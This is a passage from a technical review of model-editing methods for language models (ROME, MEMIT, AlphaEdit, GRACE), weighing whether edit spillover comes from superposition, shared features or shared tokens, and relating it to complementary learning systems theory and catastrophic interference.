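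Kurtosis is also a poor measure of the strength of superposition, because doubling every coefficient would leave it unchanged. It can increase with model size even if the same facts overlap as much as before. Suppose that 14 of the 16,256 coefficients between different facts equal 1 and the rest are normally distributed with a typical size of 1/√d, where d is the layer's width. Widening the layer from GPT-2 Small's size to GPT-J's then raises the kurtosis from about 610 to about 1,010, even though the 14 large overlaps haven't changed.

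A real decrease in overlap with model size would not settle which explanation is right either. More dimensions would reduce superposition, but they would also let a network replace a coarse shared feature with several finer ones. The toy networks show a related effect, merging correlated features when they have too few dimensions.

### Why Mayakovsky overlaps with Bukovsky

Hu and colleagues examined the 20 largest coefficients in the first layer (layer 0) of four models. In GPT-J, 14 of the 20 are 1.00, which is seven pairs counted in both directions. These include the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky paired with the dissident writer Vladimir Bukovsky, and Windows 8.1 paired with Mac OS X 10.1. Hu and colleagues conclude that these facts are closely related, and that editing Mayakovsky's native language to French in this layer would also make Bukovsky a French speaker.

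A simpler explanation is that the tokenizer splits uncommon names into pieces, and "Mayakovsky" and "Bukovsky" probably end in the same piece. In GPT-2, the first MLP would still receive information about the rest of the name, because the attention step comes before it. GPT-J instead runs attention and the MLP in parallel on the same input, and it supplies word positions inside the attention step rather than adding them to the token's vector. The input to its first MLP is therefore just the rescaled vector for the current token. Any two subjects that end in the same token have identical keys there, so p is exactly 1 regardless of who or what the subjects are.

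All seven pairs fit. One pairs two facts about the same subject, the University of Washington. In two more, both members end in the same word, "Afghanistan" in one pair and "Croatia" in the other. In the remaining four, both members end in the same letters or digits: Ulyanov and Nekrasov, Trabaud and Rambaud, and the two pairs above. The next largest coefficient is only 0.13. Since Hu and colleagues list the top 20, any pair missing from the list must have a coefficient of at most 0.07.

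| Pair in GPT-J, layer 0 | In common | p |
|---|---|---|
| Mayakovsky, Bukovsky | Russian writers, same ending | 1.00 |
| Mayakovsky, Nekrasov | Russian poets, different endings | 0.07 or less |
| Windows 8.1, Mac OS X 10.1 | operating systems, same ending | 1.00 |
| Windows 8.1, Windows 2000 | versions of Windows, different endings | 0.07 or less |
| Windows 2000, Honda S2000 | same final digits | 0.13 |

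If layer 0 linked Mayakovsky to Bukovsky because both are Russian writers, it should also link him to Nekrasov. By the same reasoning, two versions of Windows should overlap more than Windows and Mac OS do. The pair in the last row, an operating system and a sports car, also fits the token explanation. Tokenizers of this kind usually treat "2000" with and without a preceding space as different tokens, which may have similar but not identical vectors.

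The GPT-2 results also support this. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token and runs attention before the MLP, so subjects with the same ending should have similar but not identical keys. In all three GPT-2 models, only the University of Washington pair reaches 1.00, and Mayakovsky and Bukovsky score between 0.87 and 0.98. All of this is an inference from the architectures and the lists of pairs. Running the names through GPT-J's tokenizer would confirm or refute it in a few minutes.

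If this explanation is right, GPT-J's most extreme overlaps occur because the layer has not yet received the rest of the name, not because of superposition or shared meaning. This would also help explain why kurtosis is highest in early layers, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the kind of features stored there. They also note that the same large overlaps recur in different models. That would normally favour shared features, but GPT-2 and GPT-J split text in the same way, which could also explain the recurrence.

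A few pairs do suggest shared features. Windows 2000 and Windows Vista end in different tokens, yet their coefficient is 0.68 in GPT-2 Small, where attention could have carried the word "Windows" to the last token. In GPT-J's first layer, where attention could not have done this, the coefficient is at most 0.07.

Hu and colleagues' lists of pairs do not cover the later layers that editing methods normally change, such as layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J for MEMIT. CLARE uses such layers, and it mostly links facts within recognisable categories, as we would expect if related facts share features. However, CLARE compares raw hidden states instead of whitened keys.

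### When an edit distorts a shared structure

In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) show more directly that shared structure can spread damage. They invented 2,048 entities and arranged them in three rings, each containing all the entities in a different random order. Twenty-four relations name an entity's neighbours up to four steps away in either direction around each ring. They trained a two-layer transformer on random walks through this graph, and its internal representations of the entities also formed rings, although it was never given the rings explicitly.

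Nishi and colleagues used ROME to change single facts about who is next to whom. The edits also moved the representations of other entities, and at times destroyed the ring. They call this representation shattering and found that it coincided with worse recall and reasoning. The further along the ring an edit moved an entity's neighbour, the greater the distortion. They report similar effects for the days of the week in Llama and in Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer. Preliminary tests with countries and their cities, which form a tree instead of a ring, gave similar results.

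A ring needs only two dimensions, however many entities lie on it. If a model represents 2,048 entities by two shared coordinates, neighbouring entities will have nearly the same coordinates, even when the model has plenty of unused dimensions. An edit can then damage many facts because they depend on the same structure. This supports the shared-feature account, although Nishi and colleagues' model may also contain superposition.

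The effect of distance is consistent with both superposition and shared features. If the values also lie on a ring, a more distant neighbour means a longer δ, which moves every overlapping fact further even though p is the same.

Spillover is also limited evidence about how a model stores facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* found that causal tracing is a poor guide to the best layer to edit, so an edit can succeed in a layer where tracing gives little evidence that the model stores the fact. The spillover from such an edit depends on the keys in the edited layer, so it would be the same even if the model had stored the original facts elsewhere.

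### Do individual neurons have one job?

ROME's keys are lists of neuron activations, so recent work on neurons bears directly on this dispute. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) notes that each neuron acts on the hidden state only through its own column of the output matrix, the matrix that ROME edits. If every neuron represents one feature, a layer can't have more features than neurons, and its keys can overlap only as they do in the 20-neuron example.

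Researchers long thought that most neurons respond to several unrelated things, and superposition was the leading explanation. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that this was largely a mistake. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of the poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata also retrained an image model across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things. If language models do the same, their overlaps could shrink as the models get larger without any change in superposition.

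The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), is more cautious. It found that most neurons in a newer Qwen model have a single role or one that clearly dominates, but that some do have several unrelated roles. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features learned by a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to separate superposed features.

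In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the hidden state and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. This is close to what must be true if spillover happens because related facts share features.

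Spillover, though, depends on when a neuron fires as well as what it contributes. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" both when the answer is the writer of the fourth Gospel and when it is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The neuron's output has one clear meaning, but two unrelated facts depend on it. An edit that changed the neuron's column while correcting one fact could affect the other. An inspector who noticed that spillover might well attribute it to superposition, when the cause is that both answers contain the word "John".

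A layer could still have superposition even if each neuron's positive and negative activations each represented only one feature. If those two features were different, one dimension would represent both in opposite directions, which is the first form of superposition that appeared in the toy networks. The layer could then have up to twice as many features as neurons.

The neuron studies also concentrate on strong activations. In the parts of the model they studied, Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero on each pass, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. But ROME's detector multiplies the key by C⁻¹, which increases the weight of neurons that usually activate weakly. An activation too weak to affect the model's predictions can therefore contribute to the interference coefficient.

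Sparsity also varies between models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested what share of their neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. The share was higher in models where every neuron in a layer takes part, as in GPT-2, GPT-J and Llama 3, than in models that send each token through only some of their MLP units, like the one Tigges and colleagues studied. Between the smallest and largest versions of Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number of neurons rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Keys that use a fifth of the neurons will share many of them by chance, even if every neuron has a clear function. inneratom-ai has not yet tested Cammarata's 90% figure.

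### Superposition outside the keys

Superposition may occur in the hidden state even if it is absent from the MLP neurons. Linsefors (2026) argues for this division in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, because the hidden state needs more compression and superposition everywhere would create too much noise. In GPT-2 XL, for example, the hidden state has a quarter as many dimensions as each MLP layer has neurons, and it has to carry information from every layer.

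In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) start by assuming superposition in both places. They argue that even if researchers could identify every feature perfectly, the features would still have to interact through the narrower hidden state, so some would affect others in ways that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's task. They trained a one-layer transformer to study these unwanted connections.

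This matters for edits because W writes its output into the hidden state. The keys determine which subjects receive part of δ, but its effect on them depends on the hidden state's directions. ROME computes a δ that represents "in Rome". If that direction overlaps with those of unrelated features, a subject that receives part of δ may also change in ways that have nothing to do with location. Superposition could then make spillover worse without determining which facts it reaches. Some interference could also pass from the hidden state into the keys through the MLP's first matrix, although the activation function would filter out part of it.

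It is also hard to explain how models store arbitrary details using shared features alone. In the 20-neuron layer, the value for a subject is the sum of what its five features contribute. This sum can return "Russian" for every Russian writer, but it can't return an unrelated birthplace for each of 15,504 people. Real models store many such details, so their keys must contain something more specific to each subject, at least when all the layers are taken together. There may not be enough dimensions to keep all of these specific parts separate.

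### Separating the two accounts

The large overlaps found so far are more likely to come from shared features or shared tokens than from superposition. If superposition contributes to spillover through the keys, it probably does so through many small overlaps, which are hard to distinguish from the effects of whitening. A test has to separate the two sums in the dot product of the keys, one over shared features and the other over pairs of different features, which requires knowing what the features are.

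One way to separate the two accounts is to train models on invented subjects, as Takahashi and colleagues did, but with attributes that the experimenter chooses. Each subject's name would need to be a single token, to prevent overlaps caused by spelling. The experimenter could then calculate the coefficient for every pair from the attributes alone, as in the table for the 20-neuron layer, compare it with the coefficient measured in the trained model, and repeat this with MLPs of different widths. If only shared features matter, the measured coefficients should match the calculated ones at every width. If superposition matters too, narrow layers should show overlaps beyond the calculated ones, and these should disappear once the layer has enough neurons for all the features. The experimenter has to compare individual pairs because the average overlap shrinks with width under both accounts.

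Existing models allow a quicker but less conclusive test. The numerator of p is a sum over neurons:

Σ (C⁻¹k_e)_i (k_j)_i

An experimenter could find the neurons that contribute most to a large coefficient at the layer an editing method would use, and check what makes each one fire for the two subjects. The overlap is a shared feature if the neurons respond to the same property in both subjects, such as "Russian writer", and superposition if they respond to unrelated properties. Setting those activations to zero for the second subject, while leaving the edit in place, would show whether they also carry the spillover into the model's answer. Checking individual neurons would work best for the few large overlaps, since a small one may be the sum of thousands of tiny contributions that nobody can interpret separately. Editing methods that write only in directions ordinary keys hardly use provide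 a less direct test.

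## What does the theory of complementary learning systems say about edits?

Edits cause spillover because many facts share the same weights. Psychologists found this problem in much smaller neural networks in the 1980s, and their attempts to explain why people don't suffer from it led to the theory of complementary learning systems. The theory predicts when new learning will damage old knowledge, and some of its predictions also apply to edits.

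### Catastrophic interference

McCloskey and Cohen (1989) taught a small network the 17 sums in which one of the numbers is 1, from 1 + 1 up to 9 + 1 and 1 + 9. Once it knew them all, they trained it on the 17 sums with a 2 and on nothing else. Within five rounds of the new training, its accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20%. After another five it was 1%, and after 15 the network got none of them right. (The count presumably leaves out 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which belong to both sets.)

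McCloskey and Cohen used the term catastrophic interference for the abrupt loss of old knowledge when a network with shared weights trains only on new material. People forget more gradually. In a 1959 experiment, volunteers learned a list that paired nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then a second list that paired the same syllables with new adjectives. When their recall of the second list had stopped improving, they could still recall more than half of the first. McCloskey and Cohen's network lost almost all of the first list before it got any of the second right.

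Training a network on new examples can harm its performance on old ones, because each step adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the current example, whatever this does to the others. If training mixes old examples with new ones, which is called interleaving, any harm to an old example shows up as an error the next time it appears, and training corrects it. Without the old examples, nothing corrects the harm.

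### A slow learner and a fast one

McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, proposed that the brain avoids catastrophic interference by dividing learning between two systems. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, learns slowly. Its representations overlap, so what it learns about robins also applies to sparrows. The hippocampus, a small structure deeper in the brain, learns fast. It represents each experience with a few neurons that respond to specific combinations of features, so even similar experiences overlap little. It later reactivates these memories, for example during sleep, and each replay changes the neocortex slightly. Because replay mixes new memories with other experiences, it amounts to interleaved training.

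The main evidence comes from damage to the hippocampus. The patient HM, who lost large parts of it to surgery in the 1950s, could barely form new memories of facts and events. He had also lost memories from the weeks and months before the operation, but older ones seemed intact. In two studies, rats whose hippocampus was damaged within a day of learning something performed at chance, while rats with later damage did much better. This suggests that memories come to depend less on the hippocampus over time. In people, the process can take 15 years or more.

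A simpler solution would be to give the neocortex representations that don't overlap. Several researchers had already reduced catastrophic interference in networks this way, but the networks then generalised much less. McClelland and colleagues argue that this loss of generalisation is unavoidable, because a network can apply what it learns about one thing to another only if the two activate some of the same units. On this view, the same overlap causes both spillover and useful generalisation.

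### The penguin simulation

McClelland and colleagues showed what fast learning does to an overlapping system using a network that David Rumelhart had designed to learn facts about living things. Given a thing, such as "robin", and a relation, such as "can", the network has to activate every correct completion, here "grow", "move" and "fly". Each thing has its own input unit, with its own weights to a layer of eight representation units. All things share the weights after that layer.

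Over 500 passes through the full set of facts, the network first learned to represent plants and animals differently, then to separate birds from fish and trees from flowers. When it was later taught that a sparrow is a bird, with this fact mixed in among the old ones, it also answered other questions about sparrows correctly whenever the answer was the same for the two birds it already knew, the robin and the canary.

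They then introduced the penguin, a bird that can swim but can't fly. In focused training, they trained the network only on the facts about penguins. In interleaved training, they added these facts to the original set and continued training on the combined set. The learning rate was the same in both.

| | Focused | Interleaved |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about the penguin | fast | slow, even per presentation |
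| Other birds | much worse | almost unchanged |
| Fish | slightly better | almost unchanged |
| Plants | drift towards "can swim, can't fly", but less than animals | almost unchanged |

With focused training, the network came to treat all animals as swimmers that can't fly. Its answers about fish improved only because this is true of fish. That is still spillover by the definition used here, but a test that scores answers as right or wrong would count it as a gain.

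*Integration of new information in memory* (McClelland, McNaughton and Lampinen, 2020) explains why learning about the penguin does so much damage. "Is a bird" pulls the penguin's own weights towards the representation of a bird, while "can swim" pulls them towards that of a fish, so the penguin's representation ends up between the two. The shared weights then have to change to produce both "bird" and "swim" from that representation. As a result, the network tends to classify fish as birds and predict that robins can swim. Interleaving prevents this because continued training on the known animals keeps correcting the shared weights. The network instead learns about the penguin partly by adjusting how it represents similar animals.

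### New facts that fit the old ones

The original theory implied that the neocortex must always learn slowly. In 2007, an experiment by Tse and colleagues cast doubt on this. Over several weeks, rats learned where in an arena to dig for each of six flavours of food. They then learned where to dig for two new flavours in a single session. Two days later the researchers destroyed the hippocampus in some of the rats. These rats still remembered the new places, so their neocortex must have taken in the new information within two days. In an unfamiliar arena, even healthy rats learned slowly.

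McClelland (2013), in *Incorporating Rapid Neocortical Learning of New Schema-Consistent Information Into Complementary Learning Systems*, returned to Rumelhart's network and compared the penguin with a trout and a cardinal, which had the usual properties of fish and birds. With focused training, the network learned the trout and the cardinal quickly and with little interference. The penguin took longer and caused much more interference. With a typical fish, all the facts change the new item's own weights in the same direction, and the error disappears before the shared weights have changed much. Interference therefore depends both on how fast the network learns and on how well the new fact fits what it has already learned.

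The 2020 paper describes this mathematically for a simplified network with no nonlinear steps. It splits the training data into independent patterns of variation, or dimensions. One distinguishes birds from fish, for example, and another distinguishes the sparrow from the hawk. The network's grasp of each dimension grows as

a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) + s/a(0) − 1)

where s is the dimension's strength in the data, a(0) is how much of it the network knows at the start, and τ depends on the learning rate. The time needed to reach half of s is (τ/2s) ln(s/a(0) − 1). If s is 1, this takes 3.5τ for a nearly unknown dimension with a(0) = 0.001, but only 1.1τ if a(0) is 0.1.

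A new item can involve both known and new dimensions. The paper's example is a sparrowhawk that is small like the sparrow and fierce like the hawk. The network quickly learns that the sparrowhawk is a bird, but it needs a new dimension to distinguish it from the other two birds. That dimension develops only after a delay, and until then the network mixes up the features of all three. Since this confusion stays within one branch of the hierarchy, interleaving can focus on the other birds and mostly leave out the plants. In a simple dataset, replaying old items according to their similarity to the new one cut the number of presentations per round by a factor of 2.5.

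### An edit as focused learning

In this theory's terms, a localized weight edit is focused learning in the overlapping system, because it writes one new fact at full strength into a matrix that many other facts use. The equivalent of interleaving is a preservation set, a collection of inputs whose outputs the edit should leave unchanged. In ROME and MEMIT, this set consists of keys from Wikipedia text, summarised in the covariance matrix C. Some editors store new facts outside the original weights, in an external memory that corresponds to the hippocampus.

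For a single matrix, the comparison with training can be made exact. Suppose we train W by gradient descent on the new pair alone, until it returns v∗ for the key k_e. The total change is

ΔW = δ k_eᵀ / (k_eᵀk_e)

This is the ROME formula without C. In the earlier two-neuron example, the keys were (10, 1) and (10, −1), and ROME could edit one without affecting the other. Focused training on the first key would move the second key's value by 98% of δ (99/101).

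Now suppose we interleave the new pair with the old ones and train in small steps until the total error stops falling. If W was already the best fit to the old pairs, the result is the edit given by the MEMIT formula, with λ corresponding to the number of old keys presented for each new fact, typically 15,000. MEMIT therefore calculates the result of interleaved training directly. ROME does nearly the same but requires an exact answer for the new fact. Neither method is purely focused learning, although both write a fact in a single step.

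The analogy also starts to fail here. In the theory, slow learning matters because it leaves time for old material to correct the weights. An edit is the solution to an equation, so making it gradually achieves nothing. With the same target and the same C, a hundred small ROME edits would add up to the same matrix as one large edit.

A bigger difference is that interleaved training also changes how Rumelhart's network represents similar animals. ROME edits one matrix and leaves everything that computes its keys unchanged, so two subjects' keys overlap as much after the edit as before. The equation gives the best compromise for the existing keys, but training the whole network could reduce their overlap.

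The role of consistency also differs. Rumelhart's network can learn about a trout by changing weights used only for the trout, but the matrix that ROME edits has no weights reserved for one subject. The interference coefficient is the same whether the edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Lyon or to Rome. A less plausible object can therefore increase spillover only through a larger δ, as may have happened in the ring experiment by Nishi and colleagues, or through how later layers process δ.

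The 2020 revision suggests improving edits by weighting the preservation set towards subjects similar to the edited one, just as a network learning about the sparrowhawk would replay mostly birds. C describes average text, in which other Paris landmarks are rare, so it gives little specific protection to the subjects closest to the Eiffel Tower.

### Surprising words spread further

The revised theory predicts that new information will do more damage when it fits badly with what a network has already learned. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) tested a similar prediction in language models, using ordinary gradient training rather than an editing method.

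They had a language model write 1,320 short texts, ranging from plain facts to scrambled words. Each contains one of 12 keywords, which are colours, places, jobs or foods, and each keyword appears in 110 texts. In one text, for example, joy is most often associated with the colour vermilion. They trained a model on one text at a time by putting it into 20 to 40 successive batches of eight examples, while the model was also learning from instructions or Wikipedia. They then measured how much more likely the keyword had become after unrelated openings on the same theme, such as "The color of sand typically is":

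priming = average of P_after(keyword) / P_before(keyword)

After training on the text about joy, the model also used "vermilion" for sand, polluted water and human skin. The training had much less effect on openings about other themes, such as countries or jobs. This resembles the penguin simulation, in which the network extended a new fact about one animal to all animals.

Of eight properties measured before training, the best predictor of priming was the probability the model gave to the keyword in its original text. Keywords with a probability below about 10⁻³ spread to other contexts, while there was very little priming above that threshold. This relationship held in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, and three presentations were enough to produce it, even with only one in every 20 batches. Rare keywords could have inflated the priming scores, which are ratios, but this can't explain the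 pattern among texts with the same keyword, because those texts share the same test openings and starting probabilities.

Sun and colleagues then tried to reduce priming in two ways. The first, called "stepping stones", rewrites the text with intermediate descriptions that lead up to the keyword and make it less surprising. For the 48 texts that had caused the most priming, this reduced the median score by 75% in PaLM 2 and about 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original text. This is fairly good evidence that surprise helps cause priming, although the rewriting also changes the wording. Plain paraphrases reduced priming less.

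The second remedy is to discard the largest 8% of the weight changes from training and keep the rest. Sun and colleagues found that this reduced median priming in PaLM 2 by 96% and left memory of the new text largely intact. The result was unexpected because researchers often find that they can keep only the largest changes with little loss. Sun and colleagues don't know why their method works, and complementary learning systems theory doesn't predict it. If the same were true of edits, concentrating a change in a few large adjustments could make spillover worse.

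The results fit the revised theory, but a surprising keyword isn't necessarily inconsistent with what the model knows. It can be improbable because the text could have continued in many ways. One explanation for the results is that the model has to change more to learn a surprising word, so more of the change spreads. This fits PaLM 2, where priming rose together with memorisation over the first five training steps, but not Gemma and Llama, where the two didn't rise together.

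Priming also depended much less on surprise when Sun and colleagues put the text in the prompt instead of training on it. A prompt is a kind of fast store, since the model can use its contents without any change to its weights. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports a related result for a small network that could learn only through its weights. The network learned categories better when their examples were interleaved, and it forgot earlier categories when the examples came in blocks.

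### Twenty facts in a row

Repeated fine-tuning tests catastrophic interference more directly. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, 20 invented facts one after another. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They compared training data that repeated the same statement in two formats with training data that used 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, question-answer pairs, and consequences of the fact.

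After training on the last fact, the model trained on repeated statements correctly answered 1% of questions about the first 19 facts, compared with 46% for the model trained on varied examples. Neither method included earlier facts when teaching a new one, so both count as focused learning in the theory's terms. The theory's remedy is to replay old material, but here varying the new material prevented much of the forgetting.

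A second experiment separated the effect of how the model learned a fact from the effect of what it learned afterwards. The researchers taught the model one fact and then ten more, using either kind of data at each stage. The table shows the percentage of questions about the first fact that the model still answered correctly.

| First fact taught with | Ten later facts: repeated statements | Ten later facts: varied examples |
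|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0 | 47.8 |
| Varied examples | 7.8 | 44.2 |

Almost all of the difference comes from the later training. This agrees with the formula for successive edits, in which only later edits disturb an edited fact.

Forgotten facts remained partly stored in the weights. When the model could no longer answer any question about a fact, the statement of that fact had typically kept 69% of the log-probability it gained from training. Of the wrong answers, 69% contained material from a fact taught later. Repeating one sentence may therefore have taught the model to give that sentence in reply to almost anything. Varied examples share less wording, so they would teach this habit less strongly. O'Neill and colleagues also point out that repeated statements changed the weights more, which they did not control for. Even varied examples did general damage, lowering the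 average score on a set of unrelated tasks from 81% to 62%.

They also tried making each update orthogonal to the previous ones, which reduced the measured overlap from 0.0076 to 0.0029. Accuracy on questions that required the earlier facts was 46.7% with this constraint and 44.4% without it, too small a difference to show a benefit. But there was hardly any overlap to remove. Each update used a 16-dimensional subspace of the model's 2,560-dimensional hidden state, and two random subspaces of that size have an expected overlap of 16/2,560, or about 0.0063. Orthogonal updates can still affect the inputs used by old facts, so this result doesn't rule out overlapping keys as a cause of forgetting.

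### Does a fast memory need orthogonal keys?

Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026), in *Attention Is Not Retention*, draw a stronger conclusion from the theory. They argue that any system that quickly writes facts into shared weights needs orthogonal keys, but can't have them because training gives similar things similar representations. They call this the orthogonality constraint. They explicitly exclude from this claim facts that a model learns slowly during its original training.

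Their argument starts from the simplest associative memory, which adds up the product of each value and its key:

M = Σ v_i k_iᵀ

For the key k_j, this memory returns

M k_j = v_j (k_j · k_j) + Σ v_i (k_i · k_j)

where the second sum covers all the other facts and is pure interference. In their experiments, accuracy collapsed after as few as five facts when the average cosine between keys was above 0.6, and after roughly 20 to 75 facts at moderate similarity.

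This argument applies only to fast memories that add each fact without accounting for what they already hold. For example, if the keys are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1, the simple sum returns v_1 + 0.6 v_2 for the first key, while the least-squares matrix returns exactly v_1. With d dimensions, least squares can store up to d facts without error, even if the keys are far from orthogonal, as long as no key is a linear combination of the others. ROME and MEMIT use least squares, so they can tolerate more similarity between keys than this argument allows. They still have trouble when there are more keys than dimensions, or when C describes the relevant keys poorly.

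Zahn and colleagues propose storing facts outside the network, each at an address calculated from its subject and relation. Similar facts get unrelated addresses, much as the hippocampus is thought to separate similar experiences. In a test with 16,309 facts from Wikipedia, lookup by address always found the right fact, while searching the same store by embedding similarity found it only 45.7% of the time. But lookup by address works only if the system can turn the question into the right subject and relation. Similarity search doesn't need this step, but similar facts interfere with each other. Editing methods that use side memories involve a similar tradeoff.

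### One network with room to spare

The case for two systems assumes that one network can't both learn quickly and keep its old knowledge. Hewson, Sloman and Dubova (2024), in *One system for learning and remembering episodes and rules*, argue that the early networks failed because they were too small. They trained networks with 0.5, 1, 10 and 100 times the capacity needed to memorise the data. The data combined a general rule with random variation, so a network had to learn the rule and memorise individual cases. They then trained the networks on new targets for the same inputs. Networks of the two larger sizes remembered both the rule and the earlier cases better than the smaller ones.

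The experiment is tiny, with ten examples of five numbers each. It is also unclear what counts as remembering the earlier cases. McCloskey and Cohen gave their network a cue that showed which list to answer from. Hewson and colleagues don't mention such a cue, and without one, a network that had fully learned the new targets could not also produce the old ones for the same inputs.

If spare capacity does help, language models may not have it. A network with 100 times the capacity it needs for ten examples is very different from a model trained on a large part of the internet. On the other hand, 20 short facts can hardly fill a model with 4 billion parameters, and Qwen3-4B still forgot most of them. How much it forgot depended heavily on the training data, though the model's size stayed the same.

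## Can an editing method avoid spillover?

If overlapping keys cause spillover, an editing method that removes the overlap should remove the spillover. AlphaEdit reduces the overlap by writing new facts only in directions that the keys of other facts hardly use. GRACE and WISE instead leave the original weights unchanged and keep new facts in a separate store, which the model uses only for questions about those facts. Both approaches reduce spillover, but AlphaEdit leaves a good deal of it, and with a separate store the model often fails to retrieve the new fact when a question is reworded.

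### Collapse after hundreds of edits

The need for protection is clearest in long series of edits, where interference accumulates. Jung, Lee and Lim (2026) made 1,000 successive edits to Llama 3.1 8B in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*. They measured locality, the share of out-of-scope questions that the model still answered as before, and ran two general tests. The table shows the results in percent.

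| Editor | Locality (CounterFact) | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 100 | 68.1 | 51.8 |
| ROME | 0.0 | 26.9 | 0.02 |
| MEMIT | 0.4 | 23.5 | 0.07 |
| AlphaEdit | 53.3 | 36.6 | 4.0 |
| GRACE | 100 | 68.1 | 51.8 |

The models edited with ROME and MEMIT scored close to chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. They almost never answered correctly on TriviaQA, where a model has to produce the answer itself. They also lost the new facts, and none of MEMIT's 1,000 edits still worked.

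*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a collapsed model's output. One edit in a long series placed Lower Assam, a region of India, in Romania. Asked to continue a sentence about getting there, the GPT-2 XL edited with MEMIT drifted into "Marine. Marine. Marine." The version edited with AlphaEdit wrote fluently, but called Bari, an Italian city, the capital of Romania.

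Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, increased the overlap between edits by writing each fact at the last token of the prompt, which is often a common word such as "is", instead of at the last token of the subject. After 300 edits to Llama 3, only 26% of the new facts still worked, compared with 80% for edits written at the subject, and the MMLU score was 47 instead of 57. The overlap account predicts this result, but moving an edit may also change how well it works by itself.

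### Writing where other keys are absent

AlphaEdit starts with a sample of ordinary keys like ROME's, which form the matrix K₀. It then finds the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ, which are perpendicular directions in key space. Each one's eigenvalue measures how strongly the sampled keys use that direction. Fang and colleagues discard every direction with an eigenvalue above 0.01 and make the remaining eigenvectors the columns of a matrix U. The projector is

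P = UUᵀ

Multiplying a key by P removes its components in the discarded directions and keeps the rest. If an eigenvalue is exactly zero, no sampled key has any component in the corresponding direction. These directions form the null space. If U contained only null-space directions, PK₀ would be zero, and an update multiplied by P, however large, could not change the value of any sampled key.

Because the projector is meant to protect these keys, Fang and colleagues drop them from MEMIT's objective. They minimise the error on the new facts plus a penalty on the size of the update, which gives

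ΔW = R KᵀP (K KᵀP + I)⁻¹

As in MEMIT, K holds the new keys and R holds their gaps. The identity matrix I comes from the penalty. In a series of edits, the brackets also contain the keys of earlier edits, which protects those edits from later ones.

For a single fact with key k_e and gap δ, the formula reduces to

ΔW = δ (Pk_e)ᵀ / (1 + ‖Pk_e‖²)

Another subject with key k_j therefore receives this fraction of the gap:

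(Pk_e · Pk_j) / (1 + ‖Pk_e‖²)

Only the parts of the keys that remain after projection can overlap. But the edit closes only ‖Pk_e‖² / (1 + ‖Pk_e‖²) of the gap for the edited fact, which is small if the fact's key lies mostly in directions that other keys use. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes this weakening of the edit as the tradeoff of using the projection.

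In the earlier two-dimensional example, the tower's key was (1, 0) and the Louvre's was (0.6, 0.8). If the Louvre's is the only key to preserve, the null space is the single direction (0.8, −0.6). An edit confined to that direction leaves the output for the Louvre unchanged, but it closes only 39% of the gap for the tower, so the model still places the tower in Paris. (With keys ten times as long, the penalty would matter less and the edit would close 98% of the gap.) If the editor also preserves the Musée d'Orsay's key, the two museums' keys span both dimensions, so the null space contains only the zero vector and no edit is possible.

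The same problem arises in real layers. In Llama 3 8B, each key has 14,336 dimensions, and there are far more keys than that to preserve. Liu and colleagues point out that K₀K₀ᵀ therefore usually has no zero eigenvalues. AlphaEdit instead treats small eigenvalues as zero, but ordinary keys still have small components in the directions it uses for edits, so every edit shifts their values slightly. Over 2,000 successive edits to Llama 3, these shifts kept growing and were often larger than with MEMIT.

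### How much does the projector do?

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, found that AlphaEdit's projector does very little at its usual setting. In Llama 3 8B, only a few dozen directions exceed the cut-off, so P is almost the identity matrix. When they switched the projector off and kept the size penalty, efficacy, generalization and locality hardly changed over most of the penalty range they tested. Without the projector, the formula contains no information about ordinary keys. It only limits the size of the update and protects earlier edits. In a related test with 1,000 edits, an editor of this kind scored 72.2% for locality, compared with 73.3% for AlphaEdit.

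The size of the penalty mattered much more. When it was very weak, all three scores collapsed. A larger penalty helps when many edits have to fit together, because it prevents the very large updates that nearly identical keys can require. It can't make a single edit more selective, because it weakens the edit and its spillover in the same proportion.

Yang and colleagues also lowered the cut-off, which makes the projector discard more directions. Locality improved, as the overlap account predicts, but efficacy and generalization fell sharply. Lowering the cut-off tests the account better than AlphaEdit's usual results do, because it substantially changes the overlap. The losses also suggest that the overlap is hard to remove because the edit needs some of the same directions to identify its own subject.

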